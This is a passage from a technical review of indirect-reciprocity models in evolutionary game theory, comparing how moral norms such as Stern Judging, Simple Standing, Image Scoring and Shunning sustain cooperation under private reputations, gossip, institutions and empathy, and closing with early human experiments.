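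They first held strategies fixed in a population of 90, with equal numbers of ALLC, ALLD and Standing players and 5% misperception. Standing players thought badly of each other 11.6% of the time and well of defectors 7.5% of the time. When Standing players excused 5% of bad acts, these figures worsened to 12.5% and 13.9%. With 5% action generosity, they improved slightly, to 10.9% and 7.4%.

Assessment generosity backfires because each observer applies it privately. An observer who excuses a defector when others don't creates a new disagreement, and may later condemn people who refuse to help that defector. An act of generous help is visible to everyone watching, so it doesn't divide them in the same way, though it does help defectors.

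Neither kind of generosity was enough to make the norms succeed when strategies could evolve. When Standing competed with defectors, assessment generosity raised the defectors' share from 66% to 79%, and action generosity raised it to 67%. Only Staying benefited, with its share rising from 24% to 27% under action generosity. Schmid and colleagues found that Simple Standing and Stern Judging did not evolve at any combination of assessment and action generosity they tried.

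They suggest that generosity harms donors in two ways under the leading eight, because a donor who helps a bad recipient gives up c and also risks their reputation. This explains Stern Judging well, but it can't be right for Simple Standing, where observers approve of all help. Under Simple Standing, the problem is more likely that discriminators already help too many defectors, as described above, and generosity makes them help more.

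Image Scoring may be the exception. Schmid and colleagues cite earlier work in which a generous version of it kept cooperation stable, as generosity does in direct reciprocity. Under this norm, helping always improves a donor's reputation, so a generous donor loses only c. If generosity changes the ranking at E = 0, it probably favours Image Scoring.

### Graded reputations

Another repair is to give people numerical scores rather than just label them good or bad. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) had each observer score everyone from −5 to 5, the range Nowak and Sigmund used for Image Scoring in 1998. An act that is good under the norm adds one point to the actor's score, and a bad act subtracts one. People count as good if their score is zero or higher. The scores are still private, and observers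 still judge acts by their own view of the recipient.

With scores, a single error rarely changes anyone's behaviour, because someone at 5 has to lose six points before an observer treats them as bad. In populations with a fixed mix of strategies, followers of all eight norms came to think well of each other almost without exception, even with 5% misperception.

The evolutionary results improved sharply for half of the norms. With the same payoffs and errors as in the study of generosity, Standing, Consistent Standing and Staying were each in use more than 80% of the time, and Judging (L8) almost 70%. Cooperation under the first three stayed at about 85% even when misperception rose to 10%. More grades were not always better, because with a wide range of scores a defector's score has to drop further before anybody stops helping them. Consistent Standing was in use 89% of the time with two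 grades but only 46% with three.

Simple Standing, Stern Judging, L4 and L5 still lost to ALLD. Graded scores solve the problem of mistakes among cooperators, but discriminators using these norms also have trouble recognising defectors. For example, suppose a lone discriminator uses Simple Standing in a population of defectors. A defector with a score of zero counts as good. When such defectors refuse to help each other, each loses a point and now counts as bad. When they next refuse to help, their recipients are bad, so they earn the point back. Their scores hover around the threshold, and the discriminator keeps helping them about half the time.

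From this, Schmid and colleagues derive an extra requirement for norms under private and noisy information. A bad donor who refuses to help a bad recipient must not become good. They call norms that violate this requirement "gullible". Four of the leading eight meet it, and all four take the donor's own reputation into account.

A norm that ignores the donor's reputation must judge every refusal to help a bad recipient the same way. Simple Standing and Stern Judging approve of these refusals, so defectors can earn good labels from one another. Image Scoring and Shunning disapprove of them, so discriminators lose their good reputations for refusing to help defectors. Staying avoids both problems by leaving the donor's reputation unchanged, which none of the four main norms can do.

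## Models that create agreement by other means

Masuda and Santos's question about the empathy model still needs an answer: how can Chloe know what Alice thinks of Bob?

But Chloe needs Alice's view only when it differs from her own. If the two already agreed about Bob, egocentric and empathetic judgements of him would be the same, and Stern Judging might not require empathy. Researchers have modelled several ways people could come to agree, including gossip, official verdicts, watching someone more than once, and noticing how others treat that person.

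### How much agreement each norm needs

Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, measure agreement by h_G, the probability that one person thinks well of someone given that another person does. h_G equals g, the share of good opinions, if opinions are independent, and 1 if reputations are public. Observers in this model always judge by their own view, and intended help never fails.

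Suppose Alice thinks well of Bob. Under Stern Judging, helping him raises her chance of a good label by 1 − 2e2 if the observer thinks well of him too, and lowers it by the same amount if the observer doesn't. Helping therefore pays when

b(1 − 2e2)(2h_G − 1) > c.

With b = 5, c = 1 and e2 = 0.02, h_G must be above 60%. Without empathy or communication, it is 50% even if everybody watches every act, so Alice would do better if she never helped.

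Simple Standing has the opposite problem. Helping never damages Alice's reputation, so if she thinks badly of Bob, refusing him benefits her only if the chance that the observer thinks well of him is below c/[b(1 − 2e2)], about 21%. Solving this together with the equation for g shows that discriminators keep ALLC out only when h_G is above 99.5%. Below that level, discriminators settle into a mixture with ALLC players. Even when everyone watches every act, h_G is only about 98%, which is too low to keep ALLC out at b = 5.

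Murase and Hilbe also proved that no norm of this kind makes cooperation evolutionarily stable when opinions are independent. Alice then can't infer the observer's opinion of Bob from her own, so she gains nothing by acting on hers. Depending on the payoffs, she would do best to help everyone or to help no one. At best, all strategies earn the same payoff. The proof covers populations that start with a single strategy, so it doesn't rule out the mixture of ALLC players and discriminators that forms under Simple Standing.

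Empathy avoids the problems caused by disagreement while leaving opinions independent. An empathetic observer judges Alice by Alice's opinion of Bob, so it is in Alice's interest to act on that opinion.

### Gossip

Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin published a model of gossip in 2024, which Murase and Hilbe describe and build into their own. People play and judge as in the empathy study, and a period of gossip follows. In each gossip event, one person takes over another person's opinion of some third person. The length of this period, τ, controls agreement:

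1 − h_G = (1 − g)e^(−τ).

Without gossip, opinions are independent. As τ grows, they become public.

The formula implies that gossip and empathy have the same effect on reputations. The probability that the donor thinks well of the recipient and the observer does not is g(1 − g) when opinions are independent. Gossip multiplies this by e^(−τ). Empathy leaves the disagreements in place, but they affect only the share 1 − E of judgements. The equations are otherwise identical, so gossip of duration τ produces the same average reputations as empathy of

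E = 1 − e^(−τ).

So Stern Judging can work without empathy if the donor and the observer rely on the same opinion of the recipient, and agreement achieves this as well as perspective-taking does. The same conversion works for Simple Standing and Shunning. Morsky and colleagues note that agreement makes no difference to average reputations under Image Scoring.

Murase and Hilbe give a formula for the gossip duration above which discriminators are stable under Stern Judging. At b = 5, c = 1 and e2 = 0.02, this duration is about 0.11, which corresponds to E = 0.11, the lowest empathy at which discriminators can keep out a rare defector. Stern Judging starts to work at this duration, but they give no figure for when it overtakes the other norms. If the 2019 ranking carries over, Image Scoring should do best with little gossip and Stern Judging with a lot. Under Simple Standing, discriminators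 stop mixing with ALLC at a duration of about 1.5.

These durations require many gossip events, although they sound short. Each event replaces one opinion with a copy of another, which often changes nothing. In a population of N people, an event reduces the expected disagreement about the person under discussion by a proportion of about 2/N². The number of events needed per opinion in the population is therefore about τN/2. The table gives the figures for 100 people with both error rates at 0.02.

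| Gossip duration | Equivalent empathy | Gossip events per opinion | h_G, Stern Judging | h_G, Simple Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 83% |
| 0.29 | 0.25 | 14 | 73% | 92% |
| 0.69 | 0.5 | 34 | 92% | 97% |
| 1.39 | 0.75 | 69 | 98% | 99% |

Reaching even the threshold of 0.11 takes five or six events per opinion, and in a population of 1,000 it would take more than fifty. Murase and Hilbe suggest that the difficulty of aligning opinions limits the size of groups that can cooperate. But random one-to-one gossip is particularly slow, and a few people with large audiences would align opinions much faster.

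Gossip also tends to stay within social circles. In Kessinger and colleagues' model of gossip groups, the population is split into K equal groups, so a randomly chosen donor and observer share a group with probability 1/K. Having K groups should therefore have the same effect as empathy of 1/K. If so, discriminators under Stern Judging can keep out defectors with up to eight groups when b is five times c, but with at most three when b is twice c.

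Kessinger and colleagues found that Simple Standing supports stable cooperation with any number of groups, in an example where b was twice c. Stern Judging could support cooperation with more groups when people interacted mainly within their own. However, Kawakatsu and colleagues found that sharing views within groups leads people to help members of their own group more than outsiders, even though no strategy in the model takes group membership into account. The gap was widest under Stern Judging.

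### A public institution

An institution can align opinions without gossip. In the 2021 model by Radzvilavicius and colleagues, the institution consists of Q observers, each of whom watches one random act by every person and judges it by the norm. The institution announces that a person is good if at least a share q of the observers judge them good. Everybody else acts on the announcement.

A strict institution announces that a person is good only if all Q members approve of them, while a tolerant one needs only one member to approve. If each member approves with probability g, the strict institution announces that the person is good with probability g^Q, and the tolerant one does so with probability 1 − (1 − g)^Q. An institution with one member is the ordinary model of public reputations.

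A second member can change the results completely. The cooperation rates below are for a population of discriminators and were calculated from the paper's equations with both error rates at 0.02.

| Norm | One member | Two members, strict | Two members, tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | 94% | 91% | 98% |
| Simple Standing | 94% | 91% | 98% |
| Image Scoring | 33% | 0% | 98% |
| Shunning | 33% | 0% | 98% |

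A tolerant institution stops bad reputations from spreading under Image Scoring and Shunning, because it rates a donor as bad only if both of its members see the donor in an interaction that counts as bad under the norm.

When Radzvilavicius and colleagues let strategies evolve in populations of 50, tolerant institutions produced the most cooperation under Image Scoring and Shunning. Strict institutions produced the most under Stern Judging and Simple Standing, even though discriminators help each other less when institutions are strict. The researchers suggest that strict institutions are better at keeping defectors in check.

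The payoffs suggest that protection against ALLC is another reason. Under Stern Judging, a strict pair increases a lone ALLC player's disadvantage from 0.215 to about 0.71, while a tolerant pair reduces it to 0.002, which is too small to stop ALLC from spreading by chance.

With a suitable institution, Image Scoring and Shunning supported about as much cooperation as Stern Judging. The best institution always had more than one member, and two were usually enough. The usual ranking for public reputations, with Stern Judging first and Shunning far behind, therefore depends on the assumption that everyone adopts a single observer's judgments.

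People also have to be willing to follow the institution. Radzvilavicius and colleagues introduced one follower into a population of discriminators who relied on their own opinions, and found that following the institution could often spread. Under Stern Judging, it spread much more readily if the institution was strict. Once everybody followed the institution, anyone who went back to private judgement did worse, because they refused to help people whom the public considered good and so lost their own good reputation. Empathetic populations generally had less reason to follow the institution, since they were already cooperating.

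Their model doesn't explain where the institution comes from, and it leaves out corruption, such as members selling good verdicts. It also treats the institution as free. They estimate that people would be willing to pay a tax of up to b − cρ per round to support one, where ρ is the lowest ratio of b to c at which the institution's followers can replace defectors. Any part of that tax the institution uses up reduces welfare.

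### Looking twice

In *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024) model observers who do not communicate. Each observer watches M acts by the same donor, judges each one using the norm and their own view of the recipient, and considers the donor good if they judged at least a share q of the acts good. They favour the rule "look twice, forgive once", with M = 2 and q = ½, so one good act out of two is enough.

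This is the tolerant institution's rule, but each person applies it alone. With b = 5, c = 1 and 2% errors, discriminators who used it were stable against ALLC and ALLD under all four norms, and considered each other good more than 99.8% of the time. Michel-Mata and colleagues report this figure as the cooperation rate, but 2% of intended help fails, so people help in about 98% of encounters, close to the maximum. Requiring both acts to be good worked worse than judging on one act.

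Under Stern Judging, looking at two of a person's actions stops mistaken opinions from multiplying. An observer forms a bad opinion only after seeing two apparently bad acts by the same person, which rarely happens while most opinions are good. People still form their opinions independently, but they think well of nearly everyone, so two people would disagree about a third person only about 0.4% of the time.

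This seems to conflict with Murase and Hilbe's proof that independent opinions rule out stable cooperation. The proof relies on a person's chance of being labelled good rising in proportion to how often they help, but this is no longer true if observers forgive one bad act in two. Occasional refusals then lower a person's reputation very little, while frequent refusals lower it much more. The best policy is to help most people but not all, so discriminators can do better than both ALLC and ALLD.

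Newcomers who help at random cause the same difficulty. Michel-Mata and colleagues found that, under Image Scoring, players who helped more than 80% of the time, but not always, could invade a population that looked at two actions and forgave one bad one. A mixture of tolerant and strict observers kept out random helpers at every rate of helping tested. This is consistent with Murase and Hilbe's proof, which doesn't cover mixtures.

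When Michel-Mata and colleagues allowed both tolerant and strict observers to evolve, the share of good opinions in the cooperative state was 99.8% under Stern Judging and Shunning, 99.5% under Image Scoring and 99.4% under Simple Standing. These differences are too small to matter for welfare, but the norm still affects how easily cooperation begins. In a population of defectors under Stern Judging, the equations imply that looking twice raises the share of good opinions from 50% to about 62%, so a lone discriminator wastes even more help on defectors. Michel-Mata and colleagues confirm that a rare discriminator who looks twice can't invade such a population. Under Image Scoring, only about 4% of opinions of defectors are good.

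Even when information was free, populations usually evolved to use the smallest number of observations available above one. Better-informed observers recognise more people as good and help them, while less-informed ones can refuse slightly more often without losing their own reputations. Using more observations was advantageous only when errors were common or b was very large.

The rule also worked when people disagreed about the norm itself. When some used Stern Judging and others Image Scoring, cooperation remained above 97.5% in the populations that settled on discriminators. The results were less uniform when the researchers varied the payoffs, error rates and number of observations. Of the 76 cooperative states they recorded under Stern Judging, five had cooperation below 90%, and the lowest was 30%.

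### Judging the recipient as well

In most models, an observer who watches Alice refuse Bob changes only their opinion of Alice. In August 2026, Kobe University reported on a study led by the social psychologist Yukari Jessica Tham, in which observers also update their opinion of the recipient. In the most effective version, which her team calls "recipient image scoring", the observer sees a recipient as good if they got help and bad if they didn't.

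This offers an answer to Masuda and Santos. If Alice is a discriminator, her actions reveal her opinion of others. When Chloe sees her refuse to help Bob, Chloe can infer that Alice thinks badly of him, without having to ask Alice or trust what she says. Under recipient image scoring, Chloe then adopts that opinion. This may come too late to change how she judges Alice for that refusal, but the two now agree about Bob, and Chloe won't condemn the next person who refuses him. Any other observers also come to agree about him.

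Tham and her colleagues used the supercomputer Fugaku to test more than a million combinations of norms. They found 61 that were evolutionarily stable and highly cooperative. All of them included some way of updating the recipient's reputation, though not necessarily recipient image scoring.

In a rough calculation, recipient image scoring removes most disagreement under Stern Judging without empathy, gossip or an institution. The calculation assumes that everyone is a discriminator and watches every act. Each observer judges the donor by their own earlier view of the recipient, then applies recipient image scoring with the same 2% chance of a wrong label. Execution errors are also 2%. Two people then disagree about a third person 7% of the time, compared with 50% if they judge only donors. The share of good opinions rises from 50% to 86%, and people help in about 85% of encounters. At b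 = 5 and c = 1, discriminators earn 3.4, while a lone ALLD player would earn about 0.8 and a lone ALLC player about 3.0.

Under the same assumptions, recipient image scoring slightly lowers Simple Standing's share of good opinions, from about 94% to 91%. Observers already agree about most people under this norm, and the victim of someone else's mistake can now lose a good reputation. In a population of discriminators, recipient image scoring therefore brings Stern Judging close to Simple Standing but not past it.

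Before this study, *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates* (Murase and Hilbe, 2023) had included judgements of recipients in a model with public information. *The Other Side of the Coin* (Glaubitz and Fu, 2024) extended that model by varying how often observers update the recipient's reputation and how often they update the donor's. Of 65,536 possible norms, 512 were stable with almost complete cooperation when errors were rare, and all 512 judge donors in the same way as one of the leading eight.

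Glaubitz and Fu found that leniency towards recipients involves a trade-off. Under what they call a forgiving norm, a bad person becomes good again when a good donor refuses to help them. This raises cooperation, but defectors can regain a good reputation without ever helping. If half of all updates concern recipients, b has to be more than about twice c to keep defectors out. Under an unforgiving norm, a bad person who is refused stays bad. People then help less, but b needs to be only slightly larger than c.

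Recipient image scoring is unforgiving. When reputations are already public, it can only harm a population of discriminators under Stern Judging or Simple Standing. If half of all updates concern recipients and the error rate is 2%, it lowers cooperation from about 94% to 91%. It is worth using only if people would otherwise disagree about reputations.

Tham warns that the same habit could contribute to exclusion and bullying, if people treat someone badly just because they see others doing so. Under this rule, if one person wrongly thinks badly of Bob and refuses him, everyone watching thinks badly of him too. The next donor then refuses him, which seems to confirm the opinion, although Bob has done nothing. He can regain his good name by acting well as a donor, but he may lose it again the next time somebody refuses him. This hardly affects average welfare if it happens to only a few people.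 Tham adds that researchers still have to find out whether people form reputations in this way.

### Shared stereotypes

People can also agree by judging whole groups instead of individuals. In the model by Kawakatsu and colleagues, an observer watches one random member of a group and applies the verdict to everyone in it. These stereotypes are less precise than individual reputations, but relying on them can still increase cooperation if people share them more widely than individual reputations, and reduces it if they share them less widely. How widely people share a view therefore matters more for cooperation among discriminators than how precise the view is.

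That result assumes nobody stops being a discriminator. Kawakatsu and colleagues found that stereotyping can spread and become hard to displace even when it lowers cooperation, and that it makes a population vulnerable to defectors. A defector in a large group hardly affects the group's reputation and receives the same help as its other members. Helping earns no reward if people's opinion of the defector doesn't depend on what the defector does, even though they may all agree.

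## Whether empathy and cooperative norms evolve

In the models so far, everyone in a population has the same norm and the same fixed level of empathy. But people can change both by copying others who do better. A norm or level of empathy then spreads if it benefits the individuals who adopt it, even if another would give the population a higher average payoff.

### A mutant with slightly different empathy

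Radzvilavicius and colleagues treated empathy as a trait that people copy from one another. They used adaptive dynamics, a method for studying traits that change in small steps. Everyone in the population is a discriminator. The residents all have the same empathy value, E, and a single mutant has a slightly different one. If the mutant earns more than the residents, its value spreads until everyone has it, and the comparison starts again with another mutant.

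Let u be the share of residents whom the mutant considers good, and v the share of residents who consider the mutant good. The payoffs are

resident: (1 − e1)(b − c)g

mutant: (1 − e1)(bv − cu).

A mutant with more empathy more often excuses donors who disagree with them about a recipient. They therefore think well of more people (u rises) and help more people. Each extra person costs them c, but helping can also improve their reputation. Let R be the amount by which meaning to help someone, instead of refusing, raises the mutant's chance of a good label from a resident. More empathy pays when

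bR > c.

The equations for reputations give R for each norm:

Stern Judging: R = (1 − E)(ε − e2)(2g − 1) − E e1(1 − 2e2)

Simple Standing: R = (1 − E)(ε − e2)g − E e1(1 − 2e2)

Shunning: R = (ε − e2)[E + (1 − E)g].

In the first line, the resident judges egocentrically with probability 1 − E. Helping then raises the mutant's chance of a good label by ε − e2 if the resident thinks well of the recipient, and lowers it by the same amount if the resident thinks badly of them. With probability E, the resident uses the mutant's own view and approves whether the mutant helps or refuses, but helping is slightly worse for the mutant's reputation because help sometimes fails.

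The values of bR below are for b = 5, c = 1 and 2% errors. Empathy rises where bR is above 1 and falls where it is below 1.

| Gain from helping one more person (bR) | E = 0 | E = 0.25 | E = 0.5 | E = 0.75 | E = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.52 | 0.95 | −0.10 |
| Simple Standing | 3.92 | 3.15 | 2.15 | 1.05 | −0.10 |
| Shunning | 0.10 | 1.27 | 2.44 | 3.61 | 4.70 |

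Image Scoring is missing because empathy doesn't affect judgements under this norm. People with different values of E earn the same payoff, so selection doesn't act on E and it drifts at random.

### Stern Judging: a threshold and a resting point

Under Stern Judging, helping more people brings the helper a net benefit only at intermediate levels of empathy (E). It gains the helper nothing at E = 0, because egocentric observers are as likely to condemn help as to approve of it, or at E = 1, because observers excuse every refusal.

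The published formula gives this range a lower limit of 0.27 and an upper limit of 0.73. The printed equation for the mutant's reputation appears to swap two small error terms, and correcting this gives 0.25 and 0.74, in line with the table. E moves to the upper limit and stays there if it starts above the lower one, but falls to zero if it starts below. Once E drops below about 0.11, discriminators can no longer keep out ordinary defectors, so ALLD eventually takes over. E then drifts, because nobody acts on their opinions.

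A larger benefit widens the range. At b = 10, the formula gives limits of 0.14 and 0.86. When b is less than about 3.4 times c, the range disappears and empathy always falls.

Individual advantage conflicts with group benefit at both low and high empathy (E). At E = 0.2, the average payoff is 2.39. Everyone would earn more if everyone were more empathetic, but the first person to become more empathetic earns less than the others. At E = 1, the average payoff is 3.77, but a slightly less empathetic person can refuse more people and still be excused. Empathy therefore falls to about 0.73, where people help in 91% of encounters and earn 3.64, only about 3% less than at E = 1.

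Selection on empathy takes the population to a resting point where discriminators can only just keep out defectors, who think badly of everybody and never help. The net gain from helping another person, bR − c, doesn't depend on how many people a mutant already helps. It is zero at the resting point, so a defector earns as much as everyone else. Nowak suggested these defectors in his review, and they can invade when E is above 0.74.

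### Shunning and Simple Standing

Under Shunning, the published formula gives a threshold of 0.19. Empathy (E) rises to 1 if it starts above this threshold, but if it starts below, it falls to zero and defectors take over. Discriminators need the same level of empathy to keep out ALLD. The two thresholds coincide because observers condemn every refusal under Shunning, so people who refuse more often are in the same position as partial defectors.

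Shunning therefore selects for more empathy than any of the other norms, but even at E = 1 people help in only 33% of encounters.

Under Simple Standing, individuals benefit from more empathy even at E = 0, so E rises from any starting point until it reaches about 0.76. At that level, a population of only discriminators would help in 93% of encounters. But discriminators can keep out unconditional cooperators (ALLC) only when E is above about 0.78, so E settles slightly too low to stop ALLC from invading.

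Radzvilavicius and colleagues describe how this arrangement breaks down. Once ALLC players have spread, a good reputation brings less benefit, so judging others generously is also less beneficial, and E falls. The lower E allows more ALLC players in, which lowers E further. The process ends at E = 0, with the mixture that barely keeps defectors out. In a finite population, ALLD eventually takes over.

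The collapse may take a long time. In a stable mixture, people who help everyone earn the same as people who discriminate, so judging a little more or less generously hardly changes a person's payoff. Welfare doesn't decline in the meantime, since the cooperation rate rises from about 94% to 97% before the collapse.

To check the equations, Radzvilavicius and colleagues simulated populations of 100 discriminators. In each generation, every person's empathy, E, had a 0.5% chance of changing by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01. Five randomly chosen pairs then compared payoffs, and one member of each pair could copy the other's E. The populations evolved as the equations predict. But nobody could change strategy, so the conclusions about empathy and strategies evolving together rest only on the equations.

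### Groups with different norms

Radzvilavicius and colleagues left open which norms would win if people could choose between them. They suggested that full empathy might favour selfish norms that call everyone bad, since people who use them avoid the cost of helping and observers excuse their refusal to help. The calculation above supports this for Stern Judging and Simple Standing. At E = 1, bR is negative, so a person with a harsher norm always earns more.

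Kessinger and colleagues studied competition between norms without empathy, using their model of gossip groups, whose members share one opinion of each person. There are two groups, each with its own norm, and everyone is a discriminator who plays with everyone else. From time to time, someone compares payoffs with a randomly chosen person and may switch to that person's group, adopting its norm and opinions. Unlike in the tribal conflict that Pacheco and colleagues simulated, a norm can spread only as individuals adopt it one at a time.

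Usually one group ends up with everybody. If both groups have the same norm, the larger one wins, because its members share their opinions with more of the population and so waste less help on people who don't return it. (Image Scoring is an exception, since agreement makes no difference to how its users judge.) If the norms differ, a smaller group can win. Write g₁₂ for the share of group 1 that group 2 considers good, and so on. When the groups are the same size, group 1 grows if

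(b − c)(g₁₁ − g₂₂) + (b + c)(g₁₂ − g₂₁) > 0.

The first term compares how much members help each other within each group. The second compares how much help each group gets from the other. Its weight is b + c because one-sided help gives b to one group and takes c from the other.

Suppose group 1 uses Stern Judging and group 2 uses Simple Standing, with 2% errors. Both groups think well of 96% of their own members, so the first term is almost zero. The Simple Standing group thinks well of 83% of the Stern Judging group, while the Stern Judging group thinks well of only 75% of the Simple Standing group. At b = 5, the second term is 6 × 0.08 = 0.48, so the Stern Judging group grows.

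Stern Judging beat the other three norms in nearly every case, even when it started as a minority. The exception was against Shunning when b was only twice c, where the growth of the Shunning group would have let defectors in. Both Stern Judging and Simple Standing could replace Image Scoring from any starting size, and at b = 10 they could replace Shunning even when Shunning started with 80% of the population. Among the leading eight, only one norm, which differs only slightly from Stern Judging, ever beat it, and only when b was low.

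In an earlier model by Uchida and Sigmund, Stern Judging and Simple Standing could coexist. Kessinger and colleagues attribute this to the model's lack of assessment errors. Without errors, discriminators all help each other under both norms, so neither norm has an advantage unless ALLC players are present.

### Winning by lowering other people's payoffs

Kessinger and colleagues describe Stern Judging as both the socially optimal norm and the strongest competitor. Once one group has absorbed everybody, its members earn the maximum available to discriminators, 3.77 at b = 5, but they would earn the same under Simple Standing. Until then, everyone is worse off under Stern Judging. The following payoffs come from solving the model's equations for two equal-sized groups, with b = 5 and 2% errors.

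| Norms of the two groups | Payoff in group 1 | Payoff in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both Simple Standing | 3.65 | 3.65 |
| Group 1 Stern Judging, group 2 Simple Standing | 3.56 | 3.30 |
| Both Stern Judging | 2.81 | 2.81 |

If group 1 switches from Simple Standing to Stern Judging, its members earn slightly less, but the members of group 2 lose about four times as much. People copy whoever currently earns more, so they move to group 1 without comparing their payoff with what they would earn if both groups were lenient. If both groups adopt Stern Judging and can't merge, perhaps because they speak different languages, people permanently lose almost a quarter of their original payoff.

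What benefits individuals can also harm the population when people choose whom to meet. Kessinger and colleagues let people avoid some encounters with the other group, which raised payoffs within each group. Mutants who avoided outsiders more than the residents did could always invade unless encounters with outsiders were worth more. Avoiding outsiders also strengthened Stern Judging against every other norm. They conclude that societies in which many groups form separate judgements tend to become either uncooperative or tribal. The same conflict appears in Kawakatsu and colleagues' result that stereotyping can spread while lowering cooperation.

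The advantage of harsh norms also depends on help requiring a large sacrifice. Jiang and colleagues placed competing gossip groups in an environment that improves when people help and deteriorates when they refuse. In a rich environment, people play the donation game. In a poor one, refusing leaves a person worse off than helping, as when a fishery is close to collapse and fishers must hold back to survive. Lenient norms did well in poor environments that stayed poor, probably because helping people who don't return it is not a loss there. When the environment responded to behaviour, only strictly discriminating norms lasted.

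### Choosing a norm when opinions are private

Kessinger and colleagues also removed the sharing of opinions. Individuals who join a group then adopt its norm but still form their own opinions egocentrically, as at E = 0. In the main text, they report that Stern Judging does poorly and that Simple Standing beats the other three norms over a range of benefits. In the supplement, they call the picture "murkier" because Stern Judging and Shunning can sometimes grow from a minority too.

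The return on helping explains why a lone user of the other norm earns less in both populations. In an egocentric Simple Standing population, helping someone lowers the helper's payoff by 1 but brings back 3.92, so judging people harshly reduces the judge's own payoff. A lone Stern Judging user thinks well of only half the population and earns 2.31, while everyone else earns 3.27. In an egocentric Stern Judging population, helping brings back nothing. A lone Simple Standing user thinks well of 66% of people instead of 50%, receives no extra help for it, and earns 1.81, while everyone else earns 1.96.

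Stern Judging and Simple Standing can each resist invasion by the other once common, even though Simple Standing gives a much higher average payoff. A population that starts with Stern Judging therefore won't switch to Simple Standing one person at a time. ALLD can also invade it, so the population would probably lose cooperation altogether before it could adopt a better norm.

### Thousands of strategies in competition

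In these contests, everyone is a discriminator and two norms compete at a time. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations*, let strategies compete, each combining a norm with a rule about when to help. There are 2,080 distinct strategies if people can take the donor's reputation into account and 36 if they can't. The 36 include discriminators using each of the four main norms. Opinions are private, observers judge by their own view of the recipient, and everyone sees every act.

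Each population had 50 people. Mutants with randomly chosen strategies arrived one at a time, as in the simulations of Hilbe and colleagues. Murase and Hilbe used a supercomputer to estimate how likely each strategy was to replace each of the others. This took about 550 million simulations, each with a million donation games. From these probabilities they calculated how often people would use each strategy in the long run.

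With the 36 simpler strategies, the cooperation rate was almost zero at every error rate tested, and with all 2,080 strategies it stayed below 20%. None of the cooperative strategies among the 36 could invade a population of defectors.

This is a harder test than the 2019 simulations, in which Image Scoring did best at E = 0. Everyone in those simulations used the same norm, so Image Scoring competed only with ALLC and ALLD players who judged as discriminators did. Here it had to compete with other norms too, and it didn't sustain cooperation. The set of mutants may also have contributed to this failure. Of the 36 simpler strategies, 10 never help anyone, so 28% of random mutants are defectors, compared with 6.5% when there are 2,080 strategies.

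With the larger set, a few of the leading eight could replace defectors, mainly Standing (L1), Consistent Standing (L2) and Staying (L7). They didn't last, because ALLC could drift in, either directly or through related strategies, and ALLD then replaced ALLC. Simple Standing can't invade defectors itself, but it sometimes evolved after one of these three had replaced them.

### Many separate communities

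Murase and Hilbe then divided the population into many groups of 50. People played only within their own group and usually copied its members, but occasionally copied someone from another group. Members of a group still held private opinions of each other.

With the 36 simpler strategies, cooperation increased but mostly stayed below 50%. With all 2,080, almost everyone cooperated over a wide range of benefits and error rates. ALLD usually dominated at first, then more and more groups adopted L1 or a close variant.

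L1 differs from Simple Standing only in that a bad donor who refuses a bad recipient stays bad, so defectors can't restore their reputations by refusing each other. The two norms produce nearly the same amount of help once everybody uses them. L1 wins because it can replace defectors. Having many groups protects it afterwards, because a few groups of defectors always remain and stop ALLC from spreading through the whole population. With too few groups, cooperation fails again.

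The winning norm here fits the welfare ranking better than Stern Judging does in Kessinger and colleagues' contest. People play only within their group, so a norm can't gain an advantage by having its followers refuse to help outsiders. People who copy a strategy from another group are more likely to copy one from a group whose members help each other and so earn more.

Murase and Hilbe attribute the difference in which norms win mainly to information, since members of a gossip group agree about everyone. Stern Judging needs only a little empathy or gossip to keep out ordinary defectors, so their claim that it succeeds only when opinions are perfectly synchronised is too strong. But a population with so little empathy would be below the threshold at which empathy grows, and would lose the empathy it had.

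A good donor who helps a bad recipient gets opposite assessments under L1 and Stern Judging. Murase and Hilbe suggest using this case to test which norm is closer to how people judge.

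## How people and language models judge

All four norms agree about donors who meet a good recipient, so an experiment can tell the norms apart only by asking observers to judge donors who met a bad one. Murase and Hilbe's proposed test covers donors who helped such recipients. Most experiments have examined whether observers excuse donors who refused, as Stern Judging and Simple Standing require.

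Some experiments also record what people choose to look up, and here too the norms make different predictions.

| Norm | When the observer needs the recipient's record |
|---|---|
| Stern Judging | always |
| Simple Standing | only after a refusal |
| Image Scoring | never |
| Shunning | only after help |

Someone who follows Simple Standing has no reason to ask whom a helpful person helped.

### Excusing a justified refusal

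People reward helpfulness. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) describes an experiment in which eight groups of ten Swiss students could each give up 2 francs so that somebody else received 4. Everyone played under a pseudonym, and donors could see all the recipient's earlier choices. In seven of the eight groups, the recipients who got money had on average been more generous than those who got none. But this result fits both Simple Standing and Image Scoring.

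In 2001 Milinski and his colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish Image Scoring from Simple Standing. They secretly instructed one player in each group of seven always to refuse help, then observed how the group treated players who refused to help that person in return. Those players should lose help under Image Scoring but not under Simple Standing, which counts their refusal as justified.

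The 23 groups, which included 138 people besides the instructed players, each played 16 rounds. People who refused the instructed player were later refused almost as often as Image Scoring predicts, and much more often than Simple Standing predicts. They seem to have expected this, since they made up for refusing the instructed player by refusing others less. Twelve groups also received information about the recipients' own recipients, but it had no obvious effect, probably because everyone had already watched every interaction.

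Milinski suggests that people prefer Image Scoring because it works better when their knowledge is incomplete. If someone has a score of +15, missing a few of their acts hardly matters. An observer judging a refusal under a standing norm has to know whether the recipient deserved help, which may depend on whether the recipient's own last refusal was justified, and so on through earlier refusals. Missing just one of these acts can leave the observer unable to decide.

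Swakman, Molleman and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation-based cooperation*, used an easier task and got a different result. They had 160 people play 100 rounds in groups of ten, paired randomly and anonymously. Helping cost the donor 200 points and gave the recipient 250, so b was only 1.25 times c. Donors always saw the recipient's last three decisions. In 12 of the 16 groups, they could also click on one of those decisions to see what information the recipient had when making it. This was free in six groups and cost 5 points, less than two euro cents, in the other six.

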